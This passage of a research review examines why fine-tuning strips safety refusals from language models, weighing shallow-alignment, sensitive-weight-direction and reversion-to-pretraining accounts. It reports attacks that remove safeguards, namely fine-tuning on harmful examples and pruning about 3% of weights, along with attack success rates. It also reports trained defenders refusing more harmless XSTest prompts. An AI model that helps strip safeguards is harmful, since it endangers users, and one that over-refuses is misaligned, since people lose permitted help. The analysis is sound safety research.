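The combination works very well against the attacks. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raises Llama's ASR to 4.6% with the combination and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the ASR rises to 1.9% with it and 81.6% without it. Task performance falls only slightly except on mathematics, where the constrained Llama loses about a quarter of what ordinary fine-tuning gained. Gemma loses nothing on mathematics, with 63.6% accuracy when constrained and 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

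With the weak setting of 0.1 for every token, including the first five, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the ASR to 86.2%. Strengthening the constraint on those five tokens alone brought it down to 4.6%. With the strong setting of 2 for every token, the ASR was only 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, far below where it had started. Five tokens are a small part of most answers, so the drop from 86.2% to 4.6% is good causal evidence that the opening matters. It shows that a model that keeps its refusal openings will mostly go on refusing, as one would expect from the experiment with pretrained models.

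The constraint only helps if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do so, but someone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Other constraints on fine-tuning have the same limitation and belong with the explanation that the fine-tuning recipe is at fault.

### Putting the decision before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, make use of the shallowness that both earlier remedies treat as a defect to repair or guard. They reason that if a short span at the start governs the rest of the answer, that span is the best place for an explicit safety decision. Their model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and finally the reply.

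They trained the decision with reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations. They had built each conversation from a request known to be harmful or harmless, so they could use a simple rule to reward the model if it gave the right label and then an actual reply. In a second version, another model judged the reply, and the defender could also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

Across five test sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B with the rule-based reward. Instructing the models to use the format, without any training, raised the share to only 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to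 26.4% for Qwen. On a second set of this kind, both trained models refused more than half of the prompts. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems to understate it.

Their KL measurements, which compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions, fit the design. The difference was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded through the reply. Overwriting the decision showed that it also controls what follows. Even the untrained models always replied safely when the researchers changed the decision to "refuse". Changing it to "comply" made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than them, so training had also strengthened the reply itself. That extra protection wore off when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful reply after the decision. It faded gradually in Llama,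 while the trained Qwen3 was only slightly safer than the untrained one.

ShallowDefend is good evidence that a short early span can control a long answer. Ma and colleagues tested conversations but did not fine-tune the defended models afterwards, so the results provide little evidence about durability. The defence might not last, because ordinary fine-tuning data contain no assessments or decisions, and training on them might teach the model to skip both.

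### Does it cover benign fine-tuning too?

Fine-tuning on harmful examples directly weakens the refusal opening, because the answers begin by complying. Mathematics problems and dialogue summaries contain no such answers, so the shallow-alignment view needs a further step to explain why training on them also does damage. Qi and colleagues propose that post-training makes a model very confident in stock openings for ordinary requests as well, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". In their account, the answers in a task dataset usually omit these openings, so the model gives their first tokens low probability and training on them produces large gradients. Because all prompts share the same weights, the resulting updates disturb the openings of refusals too.

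The timing of the damage supports this view. On SQL Create Context, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten gradient steps, and was only 14.9% after more than 600. On Samsum, it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. Close to nine tenths of the damage therefore came in the first ten steps, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest. The timing may differ in other models, though. In a run that Wang and colleagues tracked, with Qwen3-8B on Dolly, safety fell only slightly while the weights were changing fastest and collapsed later.

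The warm-up results suggest a simpler explanation of the benign cases, which is that the early training steps were too large. Warm-up with the ordinary loss cut the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.3% on SQL Create Context, without reducing task performance. Adding the constraint to the warm-up improved these figures by less than one point, and the constraint without warm-up did not lower the ASR on Samsum. It also seems to matter little where the constraint is strong, since the ASR stayed at 4.0% or below on all three benign datasets with the weak setting at every position. Gemma, which the researchers fine-tuned at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, barely lost any safety on benign data even with standard fine-tuning. These results are compatible with the idea that surprising openings cause the large early steps, but the simpler explanation fits them at least as well.

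For harmful fine-tuning the pattern is reversed. Warm-up made no difference with the harmful examples (89.4% against 88.9%), while protecting the first five tokens made a very large difference. The opening clearly matters here, and the view explains the speed of the attack better than anything else in these experiments. Deeper safety training would not necessarily last, however. The recovery-trained model resisted bad starts up to 40 tokens long, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still brought its ASR to 55.2%. Fine-tuning on harmful answers trains the model on every token of those answers, so it can also weaken safety at later positions.

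Fine-tuning can also remove safety without changing the opening tokens. Lyu and colleagues make the related point that, even in models without further fine-tuning, an answer that opens safely can turn harmful later. Testing only how answers begin would miss both problems.

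## The view that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights

The shallow-alignment view is weakest at explaining why benign fine-tuning undoes safety training. A second explanation, based on where refusal is located in the weights, is meant to address that gap.

Every benign dataset that Qi and colleagues tried in 2023 did some damage to refusal. This would be surprising if refusal depended on only a few directions in the weights and fine-tuning changed the weights in a random direction. A direction is a fixed set of proportions for changing all the weights together, such as raising one weight by 2 for every 1 by which another falls. A model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions. If refusal depended on only 100 of them, the share of a random update's squared length lying in those 100 would average one part in 70 million. Training on mathematics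 problems or dialogue summaries should then almost never damage refusal.

One common explanation is gradient conflict, in which a training step that improves the new task directly worsens refusal. Guo and colleagues found that benign examples that conflicted little with refusal damaged it about as much as randomly drawn examples did. They conclude that conflict can break refusal but is not necessary for breaking it.

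### Removing three percent of the weights

The best-known evidence that refusal occupies a small part of a model comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They scored every weight in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-Chat for its importance to refusals and again for its importance to ordinary answers, then looked for weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Setting such weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact 7B model. They got a similar result by removing up to 2.5% of the "ranks", the independent components that make up each weight matrix.

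A model with accuracy above 50% may still have lost much of its ability. The six tests are multiple choice, and random guessing would score about 37.5%, so a model that falls from 58% to 50% has lost more than a third of its ability above chance. The safety measure is also crude, since it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even nonsense from a damaged model. The most convincing case is a change of only six ranks, which raised the ASR to 71% on plain harmful prompts and left accuracy at 58%.

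When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. The weights that matter most for refusal evidently matter for nearly everything else too. To find the 3% that could be separated, they had to exclude the weights that also mattered for ordinary ability.

These figures alone don't create the puzzle. Three percent of 7 billion is 210 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model changes nearly all of them, so it would be surprising if an update missed them. The puzzle arises only if refusal depends on far fewer than 210 million directions.

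Wei and colleagues also ran an experiment that rules out the simplest version of the idea, that fine-tuning breaks refusal by overwriting these particular weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca examples while freezing the weights most important for safety, which should have protected refusal if that version were true.

| Share of all weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
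|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but did almost nothing against a hundred, even when two thirds of the model was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old safety mechanism. Whatever the cause, refusal can depend on a small set of weights even if fine-tuning damages it by changing others. Later versions of the explanation therefore focus on how strongly refusal responds to a change in each direction in the weights, rather than on individual weights.

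### Fisher information

The standard tool for this is the Fisher information, a matrix that shows which small changes to the weights alter a model's outputs most. For a set of prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model itself gives to them, it is

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big].$$

The gradient inside the brackets measures how much each weight affects the log-probability of an answer. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a table with one entry for every pair of weights, and the expectation averages these tables. If the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals, $F$ describes how sensitive refusal is to changes in the weights.

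For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new models on those prompts is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta.$$

This formula is quadratic, so moving twice as far in the same direction has four times the effect. The relevant directions are the eigenvectors of $F$, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures its sensitivity. This eigenvalue is the curvature of the KL divergence in that direction, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Moving a distance $\delta$ along an eigenvector gives a divergence of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$, so a move of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 if the eigenvalue is 100, but only 0.00005 if it is 0.01.

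The earlier example of a model that opens its reply with "I" 90% of the time shows that the approximation works for small changes but can underestimate large ones. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of that opening. The Fisher information is then $p(1-p) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Lowering the probability to 0.88 takes a change of 0.205 in the log-odds, and the formula gives $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.09 \times 0.205^2 \approx 0.002$, which matches the exact divergence. Lowering it to 0.5 takes a change of 2.2, and the formula gives 0.22, while the true divergence is 0.37.

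If some directions are far more sensitive than others, the distance fine-tuning moves a model's weights is a poor guide to the damage. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, a 2026 conference paper, found that fine-tuned models that had moved comparable distances from their starting weights could differ widely in how well they kept their general abilities.

### A path that bends

Sensitivity explains why moving the weights along these directions would weaken refusal, but not why fine-tuning on an unrelated task would move them that way. Max Springer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that even if the first step of fine-tuning misses the sensitive directions, the path of training can curve into them afterwards.

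Write $\theta^*$ for the weights of the safety-trained model and $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which says how the gradient changes as the weights move. $F$ is the Fisher information for safe answers, and $P$ is the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the $d$ most sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues define the Alignment Instability Condition by three requirements:

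- Low-rank sensitivity. The top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
- Initial orthogonality. The fine-tuning gradient almost misses the sensitive directions at the start, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
- Curvature coupling. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards the sensitive directions, so $\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.

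The argument treats training as a smooth path made of very many tiny steps, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small $t$, a second-order expansion gives the position on the path:

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3).$$

The term $-tg$ is motion in a straight line. The term with $Hg$ is the bend, which arises because the gradient is no longer the same after the weights have moved. Initial orthogonality makes the straight-line part nearly irrelevant to refusal. Curvature coupling ensures that the bend is relevant, and the drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is then at least

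$$\big\|F^{1/2} P\,(\theta(t) - \theta^*)\big\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{2}\,t^2 - c\,\varepsilon\,t - O(t^3),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The drift grows with the square of time. Alignment loss, which the paper defines as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe answers, grows with the square of the drift, since it is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. Squaring a square gives a fourth power, and the leading term is $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen. If the first step had hit the sensitive directions directly, the drift would grow in proportion to $t$ and the loss in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the time would multiply it by four.

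### An example with two weights

Take a model with only two weights, $a$ and $s$, both starting at zero. Refusal depends on $s$ alone, with a Fisher eigenvalue of 100, so the alignment loss is $50s^2$. The new task has the loss

$$L(a, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a s + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2.$$

Fitting the task mainly requires raising $a$ towards 1. The middle term links the two weights, so once $a$ is above zero, lowering $s$ a little also reduces the task loss.

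At the start, the gradient is $-1$ for $a$ and exactly 0 for $s$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves $a$ to 0.1 and leaves $s$ alone, so refusal is still unchanged at this point. But the gradient for $s$ is now $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, so the second step moves $s$ to $-0.005$, and the third moves it to $-0.014$. Nothing in the task concerns refusal, and no step makes performance on the task worse. The sensitive weight $s$ moves because changing it helps with the task once $a$ has changed.

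With very small steps, $s \approx -t^2/4$, and the leading term of the alignment loss is $50 \times t^4/16 \approx 3.1t^4$. The table compares this term with the exact loss for the example and with results for a different task, whose gradient for $s$ is a constant 0.05 from the first step.

| Time $t$ | Direct overlap | Bent path, leading term | Bent path, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
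| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The task that initially misses refusal looks safer at $t = 0.1$ but does more damage by $t = 0.4$. The exact loss grows somewhat more slowly than the fourth power of $t$, because $s$ also plays a role in the task and does not keep falling at the same rate. The fourth-power law describes how the damage starts, but by $t = 0.4$ it overstates the damage by more than half.

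### What the theorem establishes

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable, but their theorem applies only to models and tasks that meet the Alignment Instability Condition. Even then, it gives a lower bound only for an early period of unknown length. The bound is also useless at the start of that period, when the small initial overlap $\varepsilon t$ is still larger than the bend.

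The proof rests on strong assumptions. Its main version requires the safety-trained model to already give ideal safe answers with exactly the right probabilities, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on how the loss behaves near the starting weights. The main version also requires the sensitive directions to stay fixed. Another appendix lets them rotate during training, but the result then holds only if the bend outweighs an error caused by the rotation. Finally, the smooth path idealises plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. A real first step may therefore move along the sensitive directions even if the gradient has almost no component along them.

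The last step of the argument also has a gap. The bound on alignment loss has an error term proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows roughly in proportion to $t$. The error can therefore grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$, so the lower bound can drop below zero in the period it is supposed to cover. The conclusion may well still hold. If the first step has no effect on the probabilities of safe answers, the cubic term vanishes, as it does in the two-weight example. But the theorem assumes only that the effect is small, and the proof does not cover effects that are small but not zero.

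The mathematics shows how fine-tuning could weaken refusal even when its first step avoids the sensitive directions, but it does not show that real fine-tuning follows the fourth-power law.

### What the experiments measured

The paper does not plot alignment loss against training time in its main experiments or appendices, so it does not directly test the fourth-power prediction. Existing safety curves don't settle the question either. The late collapse in Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B run has roughly the predicted shape, but the early damage in Qi and colleagues' Samsum run does not. Both groups tracked scores with a ceiling or a floor, which makes it hard to estimate an exponent from their curves.

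Springer and colleagues did test whether safety is low-rank. They estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers, separately for each block of weights, and found that the eigenvalues fell off steeply. Some of this drop is guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions refusal depends on. It would be more informative to know whether the eigenvalues fall faster for safety than for other skills, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

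Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher information for refusals and for answers to science questions in a model before safety training, using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalue in each block accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science. The top five accounted for 66% and 52%. By a common rule for counting important directions, refusal had 8 and science had 11. Refusal is therefore more concentrated, but the difference is one of degree. Stock phrasing may explain part of it, since a hundred answers that all open with "I cannot" will have similar gradients.

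The same measurements fit poorly with the idea that safety training leaves refusal in a sharply curved spot. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduces the curvature and that benign fine-tuning increases it again in the last layers. The one-weight example would predict the reduction, since a model that refuses with probability 0.999 has a Fisher information of about 0.001, far below the 0.09 of the less certain model.

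Springer and colleagues also tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions goes with harm. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each result,

$$\mathrm{OS} = \Delta w^\top F\, \Delta w,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the total change in a block of weights, compressed by a random projection to make the calculation feasible. A judge model then rated replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. These are the average ratings:

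| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Samsum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples known to do damage | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
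| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful data than for the ordinary datasets. But it did not clearly separate the damaging Alpaca examples from harmless ones, although the damaging examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. Springer and colleagues attribute this failure to noise from the random projection or to the diversity of Alpaca. The damaging Alpaca examples are the most interesting row in the table because they do harm despite their ordinary content, which is the kind of case the theory is meant to explain. The two advice datasets are a much easier test, since their answers are bad by design.

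Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. The paper suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix computed beforehand doesn't capture, or that the bend matters more when training can only move in a restricted way. Either explanation could be right. LoRA is a very common fine-tuning method, so a score that doesn't work with it has limited practical value. The LoRA results also contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness, because Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after fine-tuning on either Samsum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before.

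Where the score works, it supports only part of the theory. It is calculated from the final weight change, so it shows that harmful runs end up in sensitive directions but not how they got there. It also rises with the size of the update. Measuring curvature coupling, the paper's new idea, would require second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which Springer and colleagues say would take too much computation for these models.

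Wang and colleagues came closer to observing a path by tracking the weights throughout benign fine-tuning, and found that the weights drift cumulatively towards directions associated with harmful behaviour. A curved path would produce this drift, but so would a straight path that overlaps slightly with those directions from the first step. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the drift grows in proportion to time or to time squared.

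### Forgetting without conflict

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, another 2026 conference paper, measures second-order effects directly, which is feasible because its model, Pythia-70M, has only 70 million weights. The experiment fine-tunes the model and then trains it further on pretraining data, which gradually reverses the fine-tuning. At each step of this reversal, the change in the loss on the fine-tuning data splits into two parts:

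$$\Delta L_{\text{ft}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{ft}} \cdot g_{\text{pre}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g_{\text{pre}}^\top H_{\text{ft}}\, g_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{ft}}$ and $g_{\text{pre}}$ are the gradients of the losses on the fine-tuning data and the pretraining data, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first part is gradient conflict, which raises the fine-tuning loss when the two gradients point in opposing directions. The second part comes from curvature and can raise the loss even when the gradients don't conflict. For example, if the gradients are at right angles, the learning rate is 0.1 and $g_{\text{pre}}^\top H_{\text{ft}}\, g_{\text{pre}}$ is 40, one step raises the loss by 0.2.

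The original fine-tuning had mixed the new data with pretraining data in varying proportions, and the higher the share of new data, the more important the curvature part became during the reversal. The loss was sharper specifically along the direction in which the reversal moved the weights, and this sharpness rose steadily with the share of new data. Concentrated fine-tuning therefore seems to leave a behaviour in a narrow valley, where even a small step across the valley raises the loss. If that carries over to safety training, which is a short run on a narrow kind of data, mixing in more pretraining text might make refusals last longer.

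The paper presents this as support for theories of curvature-driven forgetting, but it supports only half of the account by Springer and colleagues. It measures the curvature of the loss for the behaviour being lost, which shows that the behaviour depends on sensitive directions in the weights. The other half of the account, the bend in the fine-tuning path, comes from the curvature of the new task's loss, which is a different quantity. The study also uses Pythia-70M, which is about a hundred times smaller than the Llama-2 model in most of the experiments above, and it measures loss on the fine-tuning data rather than refusals.

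In the formula, halving the learning rate halves the conflict part of each step but cuts the curvature part to a quarter. Training at the lower rate should therefore do less curvature damage, even if it takes twice as many steps to cover the same distance. This is consistent with the benefit that Qi and colleagues got from a warm-up on benign data.

### Are these directions special to safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any set of directions is specific to safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the post-trained weights. The main directions of this difference are the obvious candidates for "safety directions". They repeated the analysis with models they had trained only on safe answers.

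They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. They contained about the same share of both, and no more than random directions did. But the part of the mathematics update in the candidate directions improved accuracy more than an equally large part in random directions, and the corresponding part of the harmful update did more harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any learning in these directions has a large effect.

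Removing the directions failed for the same reason. The researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update in the candidate directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they deleted random directions, while mathematical accuracy fell faster. They also compared whole updates. For the standard post-trained models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most with each other. The harmful update overlapped less with the reversal of post-training, although both the harmful update and the reversal make a model less safe.

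The evidence is limited partly because the harmful fine-tuning was rather weak in some of these models. It raised the average harmfulness of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 only from 1.55 to 2.09 out of 5, which left little room for one set of directions to stand out. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce internal activity in overlapping regions, and they infer that models don't separate the two. That inference is too strong, because two groups of points can fill the same region and still lie on opposite sides of a line through it. Wei and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activity of individual attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. For more than half of the heads, the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy.

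The objection also doesn't refute the claim that refusal is sensitive to a few directions. It concerns the directions in which post-training moved the weights, which may differ from those the Fisher information identifies, where a further move would change refusals most. Refusal and mathematics can also be sensitive to the same direction. Wei and colleagues had already seen something similar when removing the weights ranked highest for safety reduced the model to guessing.

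The objection challenges initial orthogonality, the assumption that benign fine-tuning at first misses the directions refusal depends on. If refusal shares its sensitive directions with learning in general, a mathematics dataset may affect them from the first step. The original puzzle would then mostly disappear, because updates are not random and refusal would lie where they have the most effect. The damage would initially grow with the square of training time, without the path having to bend towards those directions. Measuring how much of the first fine-tuning gradient lies in the top Fisher directions, for several ordinary datasets, would help considerably to decide between the two accounts. The answer matters for defences that project updates away from safety directions. If the path bends, those directions must be recomputed throughout training, and if the directions are shared, the projection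 would also block some learning of the new task.

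## The view that models revert towards their pretraining data

Sensitive directions would explain why a small change in the weights can weaken refusal, but not why fine-tuned models so often become more compliant instead of, say, refusing everything. A third explanation is that the model reverts to its earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. In this account, pretraining affects a model much more strongly than safety training does because it uses far more data. Almost any further training then moves the model back towards its pretraining distribution, the probabilities it gave to text before post-training. Elasticity combines resistance, the difficulty of moving a pretrained model away from that distribution, with rebound, its tendency to return faster the further it has moved.

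### Training as compression

The theoretical argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. A standard coding method can store a token of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The total over a text is the training loss in different units, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. The compression rate $\gamma$ is the compressed length divided by the original length.

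To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues picture each one as a tree in which every answer is a path of zeros and ones, and they assume that a model of limited size learns only the top levels. If the cut-off tree for dataset $D_i$ has $M$ end points, the normalised compression rate is

$$\gamma^{D_i/D} = \log M - \gamma^{D_i},$$

where $D$ is all the data the model has trained on. The term $\log M$ is the cost of encoding an answer if every end point were equally likely. The normalised rate is therefore the saving that comes from knowing the dataset. With eight end points $\log_2 M$ is 3, and a model that needs 2 bits has a normalised rate of 1.

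The theorem has three datasets: a large one for pretraining, $D_1$, a small one for safety training, $D_2$, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning, $D_3$. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. As the amount of fine-tuning data grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma^{D_2/D}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{D_1/D}}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means equality up to a constant factor. The rate for each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size.

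Suppose that pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, and take the constant to be 1. (For Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining data to all post-training data is about 130.) If fine-tuning changes the rate for pretraining text by 0.0005, it changes the rate for the safety data by 0.5, since $1{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 1 \times 0.5$. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches the weaker spring further.

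### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the probabilities at the end points follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are far more common than the rest, and that all three datasets share the same Pareto parameters. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. The assumption fits refusals badly because their stock wording makes them much more concentrated than web text. The proof also treats the datasets as independent, although pretraining text already contains many refusals.

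The theorem also has a problem with direction. By its formula, a better fit gives a higher normalised rate, but Ji and colleagues state that lower is better and read a rise in both rates as damage. Their proof for the pretraining data also omits a term as large as the difference it computes. With that term restored, the pretraining rate falls slightly as unrelated data are added, because a dataset's own frequencies always encode it best. The safety rate rises by about $k$ times that amount, so the safety data become slightly easier to encode. This happens because unrelated data flatten a mixture dominated by pretraining text, which helps encode anything that pretraining text predicts badly. The thousandfold ratio still holds, but the theorem does not show that safety training is the part that gets worse.

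Even a corrected theorem would not describe fine-tuning, because it concerns a model trained on all three datasets together, where order has no effect. In real fine-tuning, the pretraining text is absent and contributes nothing to the gradient. Order also seems to matter in practice. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Ung and others in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than before it. The case for elasticity therefore depends on experiments, not on the theorem.

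### Resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe replies. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the data. Then they trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones (going back) and earlier copies on answers written by later ones (going forward). Training loss was lower going back than going forward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.1666 from the third copy back to the first and 0.2346 in the other direction. With the safe answers, the gap was very small for Llama-2-7B (0.2845 and 0.2883) and larger for Llama-3-8B (0.2277 and 0.2709).

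Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean less resistance. If the later copies wrote more varied answers, those answers would be harder for any model to fit.

The rebound experiments bear more directly on lost refusals. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of the replies. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. In every case the scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance near the pretraining distribution.

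The pattern was stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It also grew with more pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model, across checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. On film reviews, it persisted when preference training replaced supervised fine-tuning, and when the negative reviews came before the positive ones.

Much of this would happen without any pull from pretraining. A model far from its new training data has a high loss and large gradients, so it moves quickly at first and slows down as it gets closer. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. It is more surprising that models with more safe training ended up less safe, because starting farther from the new data does not explain why they would move past models that started closer to it.

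### Where the model ends up

In these experiments, the unsafe data lie in roughly the same direction as the pretrained model, so moving towards the data looks like reverting to pretrained behaviour. Results from Qi and colleagues help to distinguish the two. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers more often than the pretrained version (88.9% against 68.6%), so it went well past its pretrained behaviour, towards the new data. Fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse the weight changes from post-training either, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that a harmful update overlapped more with a useful one than with that reversal.

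Benign fine-tuning is a better test of this view, and the evidence from it is more favourable. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on different 3,000-example subsets of Dolly, then measured the KL divergence of the fine-tuned models from their pretrained and safety-trained versions.

| Model and subset | ASR | KL, pretrained | KL, safety-trained |
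|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, most damaging | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, least damaging | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most damaging | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, least damaging | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The less safe a model became, the closer it was to its pretrained version. A change in an arbitrary direction would not produce such a consistent pattern. But the return was only partial, since even the most damaged Llama was much closer to the safety-trained model than to the pretrained one. Dolly's answers are also plain human prose, which is probably closer to pretraining text than to a polished assistant's replies, so the model may again be following its new data rather than reverting.

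Data that look nothing like pretraining text would be the decisive test. Elasticity, at least as the theorem presents it, predicts a loss of refusal from any such data, because the result does not depend on the content of $D_3$. Fine-tuning on database queries, or on conversations that give the model a new identity, does cause some loss. But the prediction is too general to explain the differences in damage, and dataset size does not explain them either. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, dialogue summaries did far more damage than mathematics problems, and a warm-up prevented most of the damage from the summaries.

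Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that does not depend on dataset size. In the ordinary loss, each step raises the score of the target token and lowers every token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the model's favourite answers lose the most. In the simplest case, with a one-token answer, the resulting push on the share of safe answers is proportional to

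$$-s \sum_i a_i^2 + (1 - s) \sum_j b_j^2,$$

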